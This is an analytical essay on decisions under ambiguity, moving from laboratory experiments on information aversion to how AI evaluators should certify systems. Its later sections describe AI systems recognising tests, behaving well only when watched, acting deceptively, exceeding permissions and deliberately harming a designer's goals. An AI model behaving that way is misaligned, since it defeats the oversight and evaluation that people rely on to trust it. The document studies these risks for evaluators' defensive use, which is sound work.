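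The table gives the value of the 80 per cent test under each rule, with α = ½ for Hurwicz's rule, and λ = ½ and p₀ = 0.6 for the mixture. For minimax regret, the value is the fall in maximum expected regret.

| Rule | Priors from 0.3 to 0.8 | Priors from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.1 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hurwicz's rule | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Mixture with expected utility | 0.25 | 0.1 |

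The mixture also changes the decision about the class of products. Suppose the regulator gives 1 per cent weight to a uniform prior over shares from 0.3 to 0.8. Approving when more than 55 per cent pass has an expected payoff of about 0.17 under that prior, which adds 0.0017 to the rule's value. The worst case subtracts only 0.000004, so the regulator uses the survey.

Banerjee and colleagues developed the theory to explain how researchers design experiments. A pure Bayesian does not need to assign treatments at random, since some fixed assignment is always at least as informative on average under their prior. But a sceptic with a different prior may suspect that the assignment favoured one treatment. If the experimenter gives weight to the worst case over such priors, randomisation becomes the better choice once the sample is large enough. With a small sample, or when λ is close to 1, the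 experimenter may prefer a fixed assignment that balances the groups carefully. The experimenter can compromise by drawing several random assignments and using the most balanced one, which reduces robustness only slightly if the number of draws is small relative to the sample.

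## Do people gather information as these models predict?

Economists have tested parts of this theory in the laboratory, mostly by having students bet small sums on draws from urns like Ellsberg's. Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 experiments with such urns and found that, on average, only slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity-averse. The maxmin rule can describe only these people, so a good test has to measure each person's attitude to ambiguity as well as their use of evidence.

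### Paying for useful evidence

There was still little evidence on how attitudes to ambiguity affect what people will pay for information, so Bricet (2018) proposed an experiment in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*. Subjects bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag of 100 blue and red balls, and receive €15 if they are right and €5 if wrong. Before seeing 1, 5, 20, 50 or 200 practice draws, they commit to a rule for choosing a colour. To fill the ambiguous bag, someone draws one of 200 numbered chips. The subjects know that 101 of the chips carry the numbers 0 to 100, but they never see the other 99. A coin toss then decides whether the number drawn is the number of blue balls or of red balls.

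Bricet predicts that subjects will value a larger number of draws more highly, and that the most ambiguity-averse subjects will value draws most. The maxmin rule does not clearly support the second prediction. In the worst case, all 99 hidden chips carry the number 50, because draws from an evenly divided bag don't help. A risk-neutral maxmin subject would then value 200 draws at about €1.27, compared with €2.51 for a Bayesian who thinks every number of blue balls equally likely. Both figures assume the subject notices that the coin makes the two colours equally likely before any draws. A maxmin subject who overlooks the coin would start from a lower guarantee and have more to gain from the draws.

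In a companion experiment, reported in *Precise versus imprecise datasets* (Bricet, 2018), subjects chose between a bag described by 10 earlier draws and one described by 100, with nearly the same share of blue in both records. They chose a bag once for a bet on blue and once for a bet on red. A maxmin decision-maker whose interval narrows with more data prefers the bag with the longer record for both bets, while a Bayesian usually prefers a different bag for each colour. Among answers that met a basic consistency condition, about two thirds fitted expected utility, roughly two ninths showed ambiguity aversion, and one ninth showed a liking for ambiguity.

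Some findings fit neither theory. Bricet's review mentions an experiment by Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter in which people paid for information that could not affect their decision. Such information is worth nothing to a Bayesian or to a maxmin decision-maker who can commit to a plan.

### Avoiding evidence that widens the interval

The coin example showed how evidence can make a bet with known odds ambiguous, whatever the evidence is. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested this with 91 Princeton students. The students bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours, for a prize of $20. In some questions, a computer first reported the ball's colour, and a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the report was true or false.

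Here the report takes the place of the coin. If the probability that the report is true could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, then the probability of either colour after the report could also be anywhere in that range. A risk-neutral maxmin subject who updates prior by prior would therefore lower their valuation of the bet from $10 to $4. A Bayesian who thinks true and false reports are equally likely would still value it at $10.

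Shishkin and Ortoleva analysed 89 of the students and classed 35 as ambiguity-averse. Of these 35, 57 per cent valued the bet the same with and without the report, 31 per cent valued it less with the report, and 11 per cent valued it more. The average fall was only $0.56. With two outliers excluded, the more ambiguity-averse students did not lower their valuations by more.

In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) found far more avoidance among 115 people in Heidelberg. They used two boxes with 21 balls each. In each box, five balls were green and numbered 1, and five were blue and numbered 2. The other eleven were either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in unknown proportions. A bet on a high number (3 or 4) therefore won with a known probability of 11/21. But if the player knew that the ball was green, the probability of winning could be anywhere from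 0 to 11/16.

Bets on the first box paid €10 or €4. For the second box, the experimenters announced the colour of the drawn ball and added €0.50 to both payoffs. Subjects bet on a high or low number from each box and then chose which of the two bets to keep. One of the five decisions in the experiment, picked at random, determined their pay. Overall, 62 per cent kept the bet on the first box and so gave up the €0.50. We can work out the shares for each attitude to ambiguity from the published percentages and compare them with the shares of Shishkin and Ortoleva's students who gave the report a negative value.

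| Attitude to ambiguity | Gave up €0.50 (Kops and Pasichnichenko) | Gave the report a negative value (Shishkin and Ortoleva) |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 77% of 39 | 37% of 35 |
| Neutral | 54% of 68 | 43% of 37 |
| Seeking | 50% of 8 | 18% of 17 |

In Heidelberg, ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to avoid information, as maxmin predicts. But more than half of the neutral subjects also gave up the money, which a Bayesian would never do. Pasichnichenko and Kops (2023) report in a later version of the work, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, that neither a dislike of complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability can reproduce the results.

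The timing of the choice also matters. The Heidelberg subjects already knew the colour of the ball from the second box when they chose between the bets. A risk-neutral maxmin subject who considers every composition then values the first bet at €7.14 and the second at €6.38, so they choose the first and give up the extra €0.50. If the same person had chosen before the colour was announced, they could have predicted that they would bet on a low number whichever colour they heard. That bet wins with a known probability of 10/21 and is worth €7.36 with the extra €0.50, so they would have chosen the second box.

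The experiment therefore shows that many people dislike a bet once news has made its odds unclear, which is close to Ellsberg's original finding. It is weaker evidence that they would pay to avoid the news. Shishkin and Ortoleva ran a better test of avoidance by asking their students, before the news arrived, whether they wanted it. Ambiguity-averse students were no more likely than ambiguity-neutral ones to give it a negative value, which does not support maxmin with prior-by-prior updating.

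Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. Ambiguity-averse people may choose a plan before the report and keep to it, or they may decide to ignore information that would only make them worse off. A Bayesian who considers the report uninformative wouldn't react either, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because 59 per cent of the 17 students who liked ambiguity valued the bet more with the report. However, that group is small, and errors in the first valuation could have exaggerated the effect.

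### Experimenting with an ambiguous option

Pourbabaee's choice between a known option and a new one is a bandit problem, in which people learn how well an option pays only by using it. An option's Gittins index is the certain payoff that would make a person indifferent between receiving that payoff every time and having the chance to try the option. The index includes the value of what the person would learn from trying the option as well as what the option pays.

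Anderson (2012) studied whether ambiguity aversion makes people undervalue this kind of learning. In a demonstration on the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* site, subjects choose between two options whose average payoffs come from beta distributions. Anderson shows that ambiguity-averse people have Gittins indexes below the optimal level, so they seem to undervalue experimentation. But they will pay more for information than ambiguity-neutral people will.

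A two-round example shows how both can be true. Suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 each round, while a new one pays 1 each round if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Trying the new option once reveals whether it is good.

| | Expected total from trying the new option first | Choice without information | Value of learning the truth before the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who thinks "good" has a probability of 0.55 | 1.325 | Try the new option | 0.225 |
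| Maxmin with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.95 at worst | Keep to the familiar option, for a total of 1 | 0.3 |

The maxmin decision-maker refuses to experiment but would pay more to be told the answer, because being told removes the ambiguity without risking a bad first round. Impatience would also discourage people from experimenting, but it would make them pay less for information, so looking at both decisions helps rule it out.

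In another experiment, which Bricet describes, Stefan Trautmann and Richard Zeckhauser found that people preferred a risky urn to an ambiguous one even when choosing the ambiguous urn would have let them learn about it. Some did so even when they would have learned everything about it. The maxmin rule does not necessarily require this. Suppose a player bets on red from an urn, learns its exact composition, and then bets again on either colour. If the share of red is q, the expected number of wins is q plus the larger of q and 1 − q. This is always at least 1, the expected number from two bets on an evenly divided risky urn. Someone who applied the worst case to the first bet alone would choose the risky urn, but a maxmin decision-maker who considered both bets together would have no reason to prefer it.

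### Signals of unknown reliability

Suppose a source is right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and a person initially thinks a good and a bad state equally likely. A Bayesian who thinks the two accuracy levels equally likely treats the source as 75 per cent accurate, and so gives the good state a probability of 0.75 after good news and 0.25 after bad news. A maxmin decision-maker with a bet on the good state fears that good news comes from a source that is 60 per cent accurate and bad news from one that is 90 per cent accurate, so their worst-case probabilities for the good state are 0.6 and 0.1. The maxmin rule therefore predicts that people react less to good news, and more to bad news, than the Bayesian does.

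Liang (2025), in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, found that subjects reacted less to both good and bad news when the source's accuracy was uncertain, especially when the news was good. This fits the maxmin prediction for good news but contradicts it for bad news. Liang found a similar pattern in how share prices reacted to earnings forecasts by analysts with no track record.

*Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) uses a test that does not require knowing how accurate a person thinks a signal is. A Bayesian's probability for an event before a signal must equal the average of their probabilities after each possible signal, weighted by how likely the signals are. In the paper's thought experiment, one urn contains 10 balls, each red or black. A second urn contains the same mixture plus equal numbers of red and black balls, but the number added is not disclosed.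 A red ball drawn from the second urn is strong evidence that the first has more red balls than black if few balls were added, but weak evidence if many were.

In one version, the first urn has nine balls of one colour and one of the other, and a coin toss decides whether red or black has nine. The second urn has the same mix, plus either no extra balls or 45 more of each colour. After a red ball from the second urn, the probability of drawing red from the first is 0.82 if there are no extra balls and 0.53 if there are. After a black ball, it is 0.18 or 0.47. A maxmin decision-maker betting on red uses the lower probability in each case, 0.53 after red and 0.18 after black. These average about 0.36, below the initial 0.5.

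Epstein and Halevy ran their experiment in Toronto in 2018. One group received an ambiguous signal. A comparison group received a signal of known reliability, because people often depart from Bayes' rule even when they know how reliable a signal is. The group with the ambiguous signal departed from Bayes' rule significantly more.

This counts against the Bayesian model but supports maxmin only weakly. Someone whose belief moved to 0.65 after good news and 0.30 after bad news would underreact to both, as Liang's subjects did. The two beliefs would average 0.475, which also meets Epstein and Halevy's definition of aversion to ambiguous signals. To single out maxmin with prior-by-prior updating, an experiment would have to show overreaction to bad news as well.

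Complexity could also play a part. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that in an earlier version of the experiment from *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022), people reacted similarly to ambiguous signals and to signals with known but complicated odds. Reactions were also related to attitudes to ambiguity, so complexity need not be the only cause.

### A test of prolonged and random stopping

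Auster and colleagues predict that ambiguity makes people search for longer than they planned, or stop early at random, but none of these experiments tests this. A direct test could have participants search for proof that a product is good, as in their model.

A subject would start with a bag of ten chips marked "good" or "bad", some of them hidden. One chip, drawn unseen, would decide the type of product. The search would work as in the earlier numerical example, except that the right decision would earn a 100 per cent chance of a prize and the wrong one no chance, with 10 percentage points deducted for each unit of search. Using chances of a prize as the reward would reduce the influence of attitudes to risk.

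Some subjects would have to commit to a stopping time in advance, while others could stop whenever they liked. The theory then makes these predictions for subjects who find no proof. The Bayesian in the second column treats each hidden chip as equally likely to be good or bad.

| Chips in the bag | Bayesian refuses at | Maxmin with commitment refuses at | Maxmin without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
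| 6 good, 4 bad | 2.60 | 2.60 | Refuses at 2.60 |
| 6 good, 2 bad, 2 hidden | 3.04 | 2.60 | Refuses at 3.58 |
| 3 good, 2 bad, 5 hidden | 2.40 | 2.10 | 27% refuse between 0.17 and 1.48, the rest at 3.58 |

To test for prolonged search, the experimenter should compare when committed and uncommitted subjects stop. A late refusal alone would not be enough, because a Bayesian who assumed that both hidden chips in the second bag were good would also stop at 3.58, with or without commitment. Asking the uncommitted subjects for their plans at the start would also separate those who foresee the longer search from those who keep postponing.

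Random stopping is harder to identify because stopping times also vary when people have different beliefs or get bored. Each subject would need to repeat the task with the third bag several times, with a newly filled bag each time and no feedback. Boredom would be unlikely to produce the predicted gap between 1.48 and 3.58, and the group with no hidden chips would show how much stopping times vary without ambiguity.

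The way subjects are paid can also hide ambiguity aversion. If experimenters pay for one decision picked at random, subjects can use the random draw to hedge between their answers. *Randomize at your own Risk*, whose main study had more than 400 subjects, found that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their decisions as a single combined choice. In Bricet's design, the decision that counts is picked and sealed in an envelope before the experiment starts, so subjects know their answers cannot affect which one it is.

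### Does behaviour show which rule is reasonable?

Whether people follow the maxmin rule is a different question from whether they should. People often misapply Bayes' rule when a signal's reliability is known, but researchers don't usually treat this as a reason to reject Bayes' rule. Similarly, the students who ignored Shishkin and Ortoleva's reports do not show that the maxmin rule is unreasonable. The Heidelberg subjects who gave up €0.50 do not show that it is sound either, since some may have misunderstood the odds.

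People's choices are more informative once they understand the problem. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang found that their subjects' choices partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the decision. After further explanation, choices moved towards those that models of ambiguity aversion predict. This makes ambiguity aversion harder to dismiss as a simple mistake, but it does not favour maxmin over other ambiguity-averse rules, and people can also find a bad rule persuasive after careful explanation.

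## What can tests of an AI system tell a worst-case evaluator?

An evaluator who certifies AI systems faces the approval problem again. Refusing is the default action, certifying an unsafe system may do great harm, and tests take time and money. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calculates that a suite of 200 tasks, each with 1,000 questions asked five times, takes a million queries per model. When a model must take many steps with software tools, one task can cost hundreds of dollars.

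A good test record can mislead the evaluator in two ways. First, the tests may have missed the system's failures by chance. This is sampling error, and more tests reduce it. Second, the system may behave differently in use than in tests, and more tests of the same kind may never show this. An evaluator who can't put a single probability on that possibility faces ambiguity about it.

### How much does a clean record prove?

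Suppose a system fails in a share r of its uses, and the evaluator runs n independent tests that are a random sample of those uses. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. If this chance is 5 per cent, then

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so after n tests without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the bound is close to 0.1 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence the bound is 4.6/n, so a bound of 0.1 per cent requires 4,600 such tests.

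A low bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures. A system used a million times a day with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would fail 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions reveal little about how the system handles other questions.

The figure of 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe, and the evaluator still needs a prior to calculate that. As with the class of products, updating by Bayes' rule cannot eliminate a prior that assigns probability 1 to a high failure rate, however many tests the system passes.

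### Stopping the tests early

Evaluators often fix the number of tests in advance, even though some results become clear much sooner. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released optstop, a tool for avoiding these unnecessary tests. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluations with fixed budgets can also underestimate what the newest models can do.

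During an evaluation, optstop repeatedly calculates a 97 per cent credible interval for the model's score, a range that has a 97 per cent probability of containing the true score according to a Bayesian model. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, or when further runs have stopped narrowing it. It applies these rules to single questions and to whole tasks.

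Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions run ten times each. The tool would have cut the planned runs by 57 to 97 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping point differed from the scores from all the runs by 0.006 on average. The cuts were largest for continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail.

Rare events need more caution. When the measured success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points becomes 1 point. In a simple model with a uniform prior, reaching the 1-point target takes about 350 runs without a success, far fewer than the 3,000 needed for a bound of 0.1 per cent. The safeguard covers only scores near zero, so an evaluator looking for rare harmful acts has to count the harmful act as the "success".

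A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent of the time. The tool is also designed to produce a precise estimate, whereas the decision-makers in the earlier stopping models weighed the cost of more evidence against its effect on their choice. An evaluator who would refuse any system with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent could stop after a few early failures, long before the estimate was precise.

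*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method closer to such a decision. The auditor chooses each test based on earlier results and can stop at any time. Ordinary significance tests don't allow stopping at any time, because someone who checks after every observation will eventually get a significant result even when there is no real effect.

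The method treats an audit as a series of bets. Suppose a system has to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time in every group that makes up at least 5 per cent of its uses. The auditor picks a group that looks weak and bets a stake of 1 that the success rate there is only 60 per cent. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.6/0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.1. If the system meets the standard, the auditor cannot expect the stake to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. Three failures in the first five tests would raise it to about 28, which is enough to conclude that the system does not meet the standard.

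In one experiment, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could establish it with only 15 to 25 observations. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that uses a language model to extract social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall but only 58 per cent in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

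Passing an audit takes longer than failing one. The auditor decides in advance how many tests, m, to allow for finding a weak group. Zhou and colleagues prove that before test m, no valid method can correctly declare a pass more often than its permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a weakness. Even after m tests, a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a weak group. Concluding that the system has none also requires assuming that the auditor would eventually have found any that existed. In the experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had weaknesses.

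### Acting on a bound

*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) explains how to use a bound such as 3/n to make a decision. An analyst gives the decision-maker a recommendation and a certificate R, which is an upper limit on the loss from following the recommendation. The method that produces R must ensure that, whatever the truth is, the loss is no higher than R with probability at least 1 − α. The analyst can set R to the recommendation's worst loss within a confidence set, much as Manski's planner acts as if an estimated set of states were correct. Andrews and Chen prove that, in essence, no other way of producing certificates does better.

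Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1 and the default action has a known loss of C. The decision-maker adopts the recommendation if R is at most C and otherwise takes the default. The expected loss is then at most

C + α(1 − C)

The recommendation can do worse than the default only if the certificate is wrong, which happens with probability at most α. The extra loss is then at most 1 − C.

To apply this to an AI system, suppose that each use brings a benefit of 1 and each failure causes a loss of 1,000. The payoff per use is 1 − 1,000r, so certifying is worthwhile if the failure rate r is below 0.1 per cent. We can rescale the payoffs so that the loss from certifying is r and the loss from refusing is C = 0.001. After 3,000 clean tests, the certificate is just under 0.001 and the evaluator certifies. If one test had failed, the certificate would be about 0.0016 and the evaluator would refuse.

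With α = 0.05, the limit on the extra expected loss is about 0.05, or 50 per use in the original units, which is far too much to accept for a possible benefit of 1. But the limit is very loose here because it allows for a system that passes the tests but always fails in use. If the tests are a random sample of uses, the worst case is a system with a failure rate of about 0.13 per cent. It passes all 3,000 tests only 1.8 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.006 per use.

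An evaluator who cares only about the worst case and considers every failure rate possible still refuses, because −0.006 is less than 0. Andrews and Chen accept that, with enough ambiguity, this evaluator always takes the default. Their rule suits someone who will tolerate a small increase in the worst-case loss. They also consider a decision-maker who, as in Banerjee and colleagues' theory, gives some weight to a prior and the rest to the worst case. If that prior is optimistic, the best rule is either never to adopt the recommendation, or to adopt it whenever R is at most C and sometimes when R is a little higher.

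The certificate accounts for sampling error, but it is valid only if the analyst has correctly described how the system's behaviour in tests relates to its behaviour in use. If a system behaves better in tests than in use, its failure rate in use may exceed 3/n much more often than 5 per cent of the time.

### When an unsafe system can pass every test

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) begin with a naive argument for trusting a coding assistant. They suppose that an unsafe assistant writes insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks, independently each time, and that a safe one never does. If the two are equally likely initially, the probability that the assistant is unsafe falls below 1 in 20,000 after 1,000 tests with no insecure code.

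On the same assumptions, 916 clean tests would satisfy a much more cautious evaluator. In the earlier high-stakes example, the floor is 0.01 and the harm is 100 times the benefit, so the chance that an unsafe system passes them all has to be below about 0.0001.

Now suppose that, as with the undetectable defect described earlier, an unsafe system passes every test with probability at least g, however many tests there are. Safe systems always pass. With p as the lowest probability of safety, and G and K as the gain and harm from certifying, the condition for a test to have value now requires

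pG > (1 − p)gK

With g = 0.01 and K = 100G, the right side is (1 − p)G, so p must be above 0.5. The table shows how the required p changes with the number of clean tests. In the last column, 1 per cent of unsafe systems pass every test, and the rest have a 1 per cent chance of failing each one.

| Clean tests | p must exceed, if g = 0 | p must exceed, if g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
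| 100 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| 500 | 0.397 | 0.623 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.501 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.500 |

If g is 0.01, tests after the first 1,000 make almost no difference. An evaluator whose lowest probability of safety is 0.01 would need g to be below about 0.0001, and no number of clean tests of the same kind can show that g is that low.

An unsafe system can pass every test for ordinary reasons. A coding assistant, for instance, might be unsafe only with a type of file that the tests don't include. But Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators of advanced systems should also allow for strategic behaviour, in which a system acts as if it were adapting to the test. They point out that this doesn't require consciousness or real desires. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions.

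In their model, a misaligned system is one whose goals conflict with the evaluator's. If the system can always tell tests from use, and only outcomes in use affect its goals, its test record doesn't show how it will behave in use. If it can't tell them apart, testing works well, because the evaluator has a good chance of catching a system that misbehaves often, and one that misbehaves rarely does less damage. In the intermediate case, the system sometimes sees a clear sign that it is in use. It may then do best by behaving well until it sees such a sign, in which case extra tests don't help the evaluator.

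Averaging more scores doesn't solve the problem. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, compare a system that always behaves well in test-like situations and never in real use with one that behaves well half the time in both. If both kinds of situation get equal weight, each system averages one half. To tell the systems apart, the evaluator has to measure behaviour in each kind of situation separately.

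The gap can reverse a conclusion about safety. In an example from the same paper, a system acts deceptively in 5 per cent of tests, below a limit of 10 per cent. If test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent. Evidence of failure is more reliable, because a system that does something harmful in a test is able to do it, even if the test doesn't show how often it will do so in use.

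### Do AI systems recognise tests?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than its predecessors.

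Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they notice tests unprompted or act differently as a result. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model recognises evaluations unprompted at significant rates and doesn't always say so. It also found that Sonnet 5 explicitly mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

This makes a perfect record hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings.

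In one test, OpenAI planted an unauthorised shortcut, and Astra never tried to use it. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that the set-up was easy to recognise as a test, and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs. This doesn't show that Astra would behave worse in real use, but it makes the clean record weaker evidence that Astra would behave as well there.

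Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a system does, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed findings on whether it does. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of models with public weights, and the models' answers changed little or not at all. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed between models in size and direction.

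None of these results gives a value for g. A model that recognises 90 per cent of tests might fail some of the others, or it might pass them all by behaving well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. Another model might recognise every test and behave no differently. A worst-case evaluator has to use the highest value of g they consider possible, and current evidence gives little reason to exclude 0.01.

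### What could lower g?

Evaluators can make tests more like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares records of tests with records of real use to separate clues in the test environment from clues in the task itself. Evaluators can remove many of the clues in the environment, but a high-stakes task may still look like a test because nobody yet gives such tasks to AI systems. If the same tasks will come up in real use, however, they should arouse the same suspicion there, so the test is still a reasonable guide.

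Evaluators could also estimate g by testing systems that they know to be unsafe. Researchers already train "model organisms", which are models deliberately given hidden objectives or behaviours. The 3/n bound applies here too, with n as the number of unsafe systems tested. If the tests caught all of 300 unsafe systems, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that g is below 0.01. The same confidence that g is below 0.0001 would require catching all of 30,000 systems. The bound also assumes that systems made unsafe on purpose are a fair sample of those that become unsafe by accident, which is difficult to check.

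An evaluator could also use evidence other than a system's behavior in tests. Kovařík and colleagues mention formal verification, which uses mathematical proof and could limit the actions available to a system. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a strategic system might learn to mislead this inspection too, although that may be harder than passing an ordinary test.

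If an inspection catches 90 per cent of the unsafe systems that pass every test, it lowers g from 0.01 to 0.001 and the required p from 0.5 to 0.09. If it also wrongly rejects one safe system in five, the required p rises only to 0.11. An imperfect inspection can therefore be more useful than any number of further tests.

However, the inspection helps only if it catches unsafe systems that the tests miss. If the evaluator knows only that it catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems in general, the 10 per cent it misses could include every unsafe system that passes the tests. In the worst case g is still 0.01, just as a second medical test may add nothing when nobody knows how its errors relate to those of the first. To rule this out, researchers would have to try the inspection on unsafe systems that had already passed the tests.

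A limited release provides evidence from real use and can reduce the harm. If monitoring and restrictions keep the harm to 10 times the benefit instead of 100, the required p falls to 0.09 even if g remains 0.01. But good behaviour in a limited release may not last either. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing. HP later issued a firmware update programmed to make the printers start rejecting those cartridges several months after the update.

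## Should those who certify AI systems use a worst-case rule?

An evaluator may run every useful test and still face a danger that nobody can rule out or put an agreed probability on. The maxmin rule offers a way to decide, but most of its theory is about decision-makers in general, so applying it to AI is an inference. A few recent papers prove theorems about delegating decisions to an AI or regulating its developer, but their models are far simpler than any real case.

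### Severe harm and disputed probabilities

Suppose that releasing an AI system brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it causes a catastrophe. Release is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 1,000. Experts may disagree about this probability by enough to change the decision. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a 2023 study of extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates differed by a factor of about 100. If the estimates for this system run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected payoff from release runs from 0.9 to −9, and a maxmin evaluator refuses to approve it because the worst case is negative.

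The severity of the harm doesn't by itself favour the maxmin rule, because a Bayesian also counts the loss of 1,000. A Bayesian who gave the two extreme estimates equal weight would also refuse to release the system. Releasing it would require giving the higher estimate a weight below about 9 per cent. Irreversible harm is a reason to wait under either rule, since a developer can release a system later but may be unable to recall it. The two rules disagree when the higher estimate is credible enough to include in the set but too doubtful to get much weight in an average.

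A defender of maxmin can say that nobody has a good basis for choosing those weights. An approval that passes the maxmin test also doesn't depend on them, because it has a higher expected payoff than refusal under every prior in the set. The evaluator can therefore defend it to anyone who holds one of those priors. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly advises assessors to ask whether the same action is justified under each credible possibility that the evidence leaves open.

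Refusal often fails this test, however. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 expects to lose 0.9 by refusing. Where neither action is justified under every possibility, the maxmin rule goes further than the advice to assessors and favours refusing. A defender can reply that release exposes people to a risk they never accepted, while refusal leaves them as they were. This reply is reasonable for a system that writes advertisements, but much less convincing for one that would diagnose cancers earlier. Refusing the latter also leads to deaths, as with the vaccine in an epidemic, so refusal is not a safe default and the rule may favour release.

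### When the system may be an adversary

Judging by the worst case also makes more sense against an opponent than against ordinary accidents, and a misaligned AI system might act where the evaluator's checks are weakest.

But the evaluator is usually unsure whether the system is misaligned. A Bayesian who put the probability of misalignment at 5 per cent could assume the worst behaviour within that 5 per cent and ordinary behaviour in the rest. Applying the worst case to the whole decision treats misalignment as certain. A maxmin evaluator can avoid this by setting an upper limit on the probability of misalignment, but tests that a misaligned system can recognise provide little evidence for such a limit.

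Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study this problem with a designer who has to decide which patients get a risky treatment. The payoff from treating a patient is 1 if the treatment works and -1 if it doesn't, and the payoff from not treating is 0. The designer sorts patients into groups, for instance by age, and knows how often the treatment works in each group. An AI can use further information, such as laboratory results, to choose patients within a group. The designer doesn't know whether the AI is aligned, and chooses patients to maximize the designer's payoff, or misaligned, and chooses them to minimize it. The designer also doesn't know how the further information relates to success, and so can't check the AI's choices, but can fix the share of each group that the AI treats.

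Suppose the treatment works for 40 per cent of a group. A designer who ignores the AI treats nobody and gets a payoff of 0. If the designer instead lets the AI choose 40 per cent of the group to treat, the payoff ranges from 0.4, if the AI picks exactly the patients who will benefit, to −0.4, if it picks only patients who won't. Without the fixed share, a misaligned AI could treat all 60 per cent who won't benefit, for a payoff of −0.6.

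Fudenberg and Liang call the set of undominated pairs of best-case and worst-case payoffs the risk-reward frontier. If the extra information could be anything from useless to conclusive, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1, so each gain in the best case brings an equal loss in the worst case. Letting the AI choose 20 per cent of the group, for example, gives 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst. A designer who weighs the two cases, as under Hurwicz's rule, therefore ignores the AI if the worst case has more than half the weight and relies on it fully if it has less.

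Fudenberg and Liang also prove that, in their model, no policy has a higher worst-case payoff than the designer gets by ignoring the AI. A designer who cares only about the worst case therefore never gives the AI any influence, however capable it might be. This result is as discouraging as the no-data theorem.

### How limits on the ambiguity help

The designer can also choose information that they know to be less than conclusive. In the group where treatment works for 40 per cent, suppose the information can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below some minimum. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas then give these results:

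| Lowest chance of success the information can reveal | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.25 | −0.15 | 1.67 |
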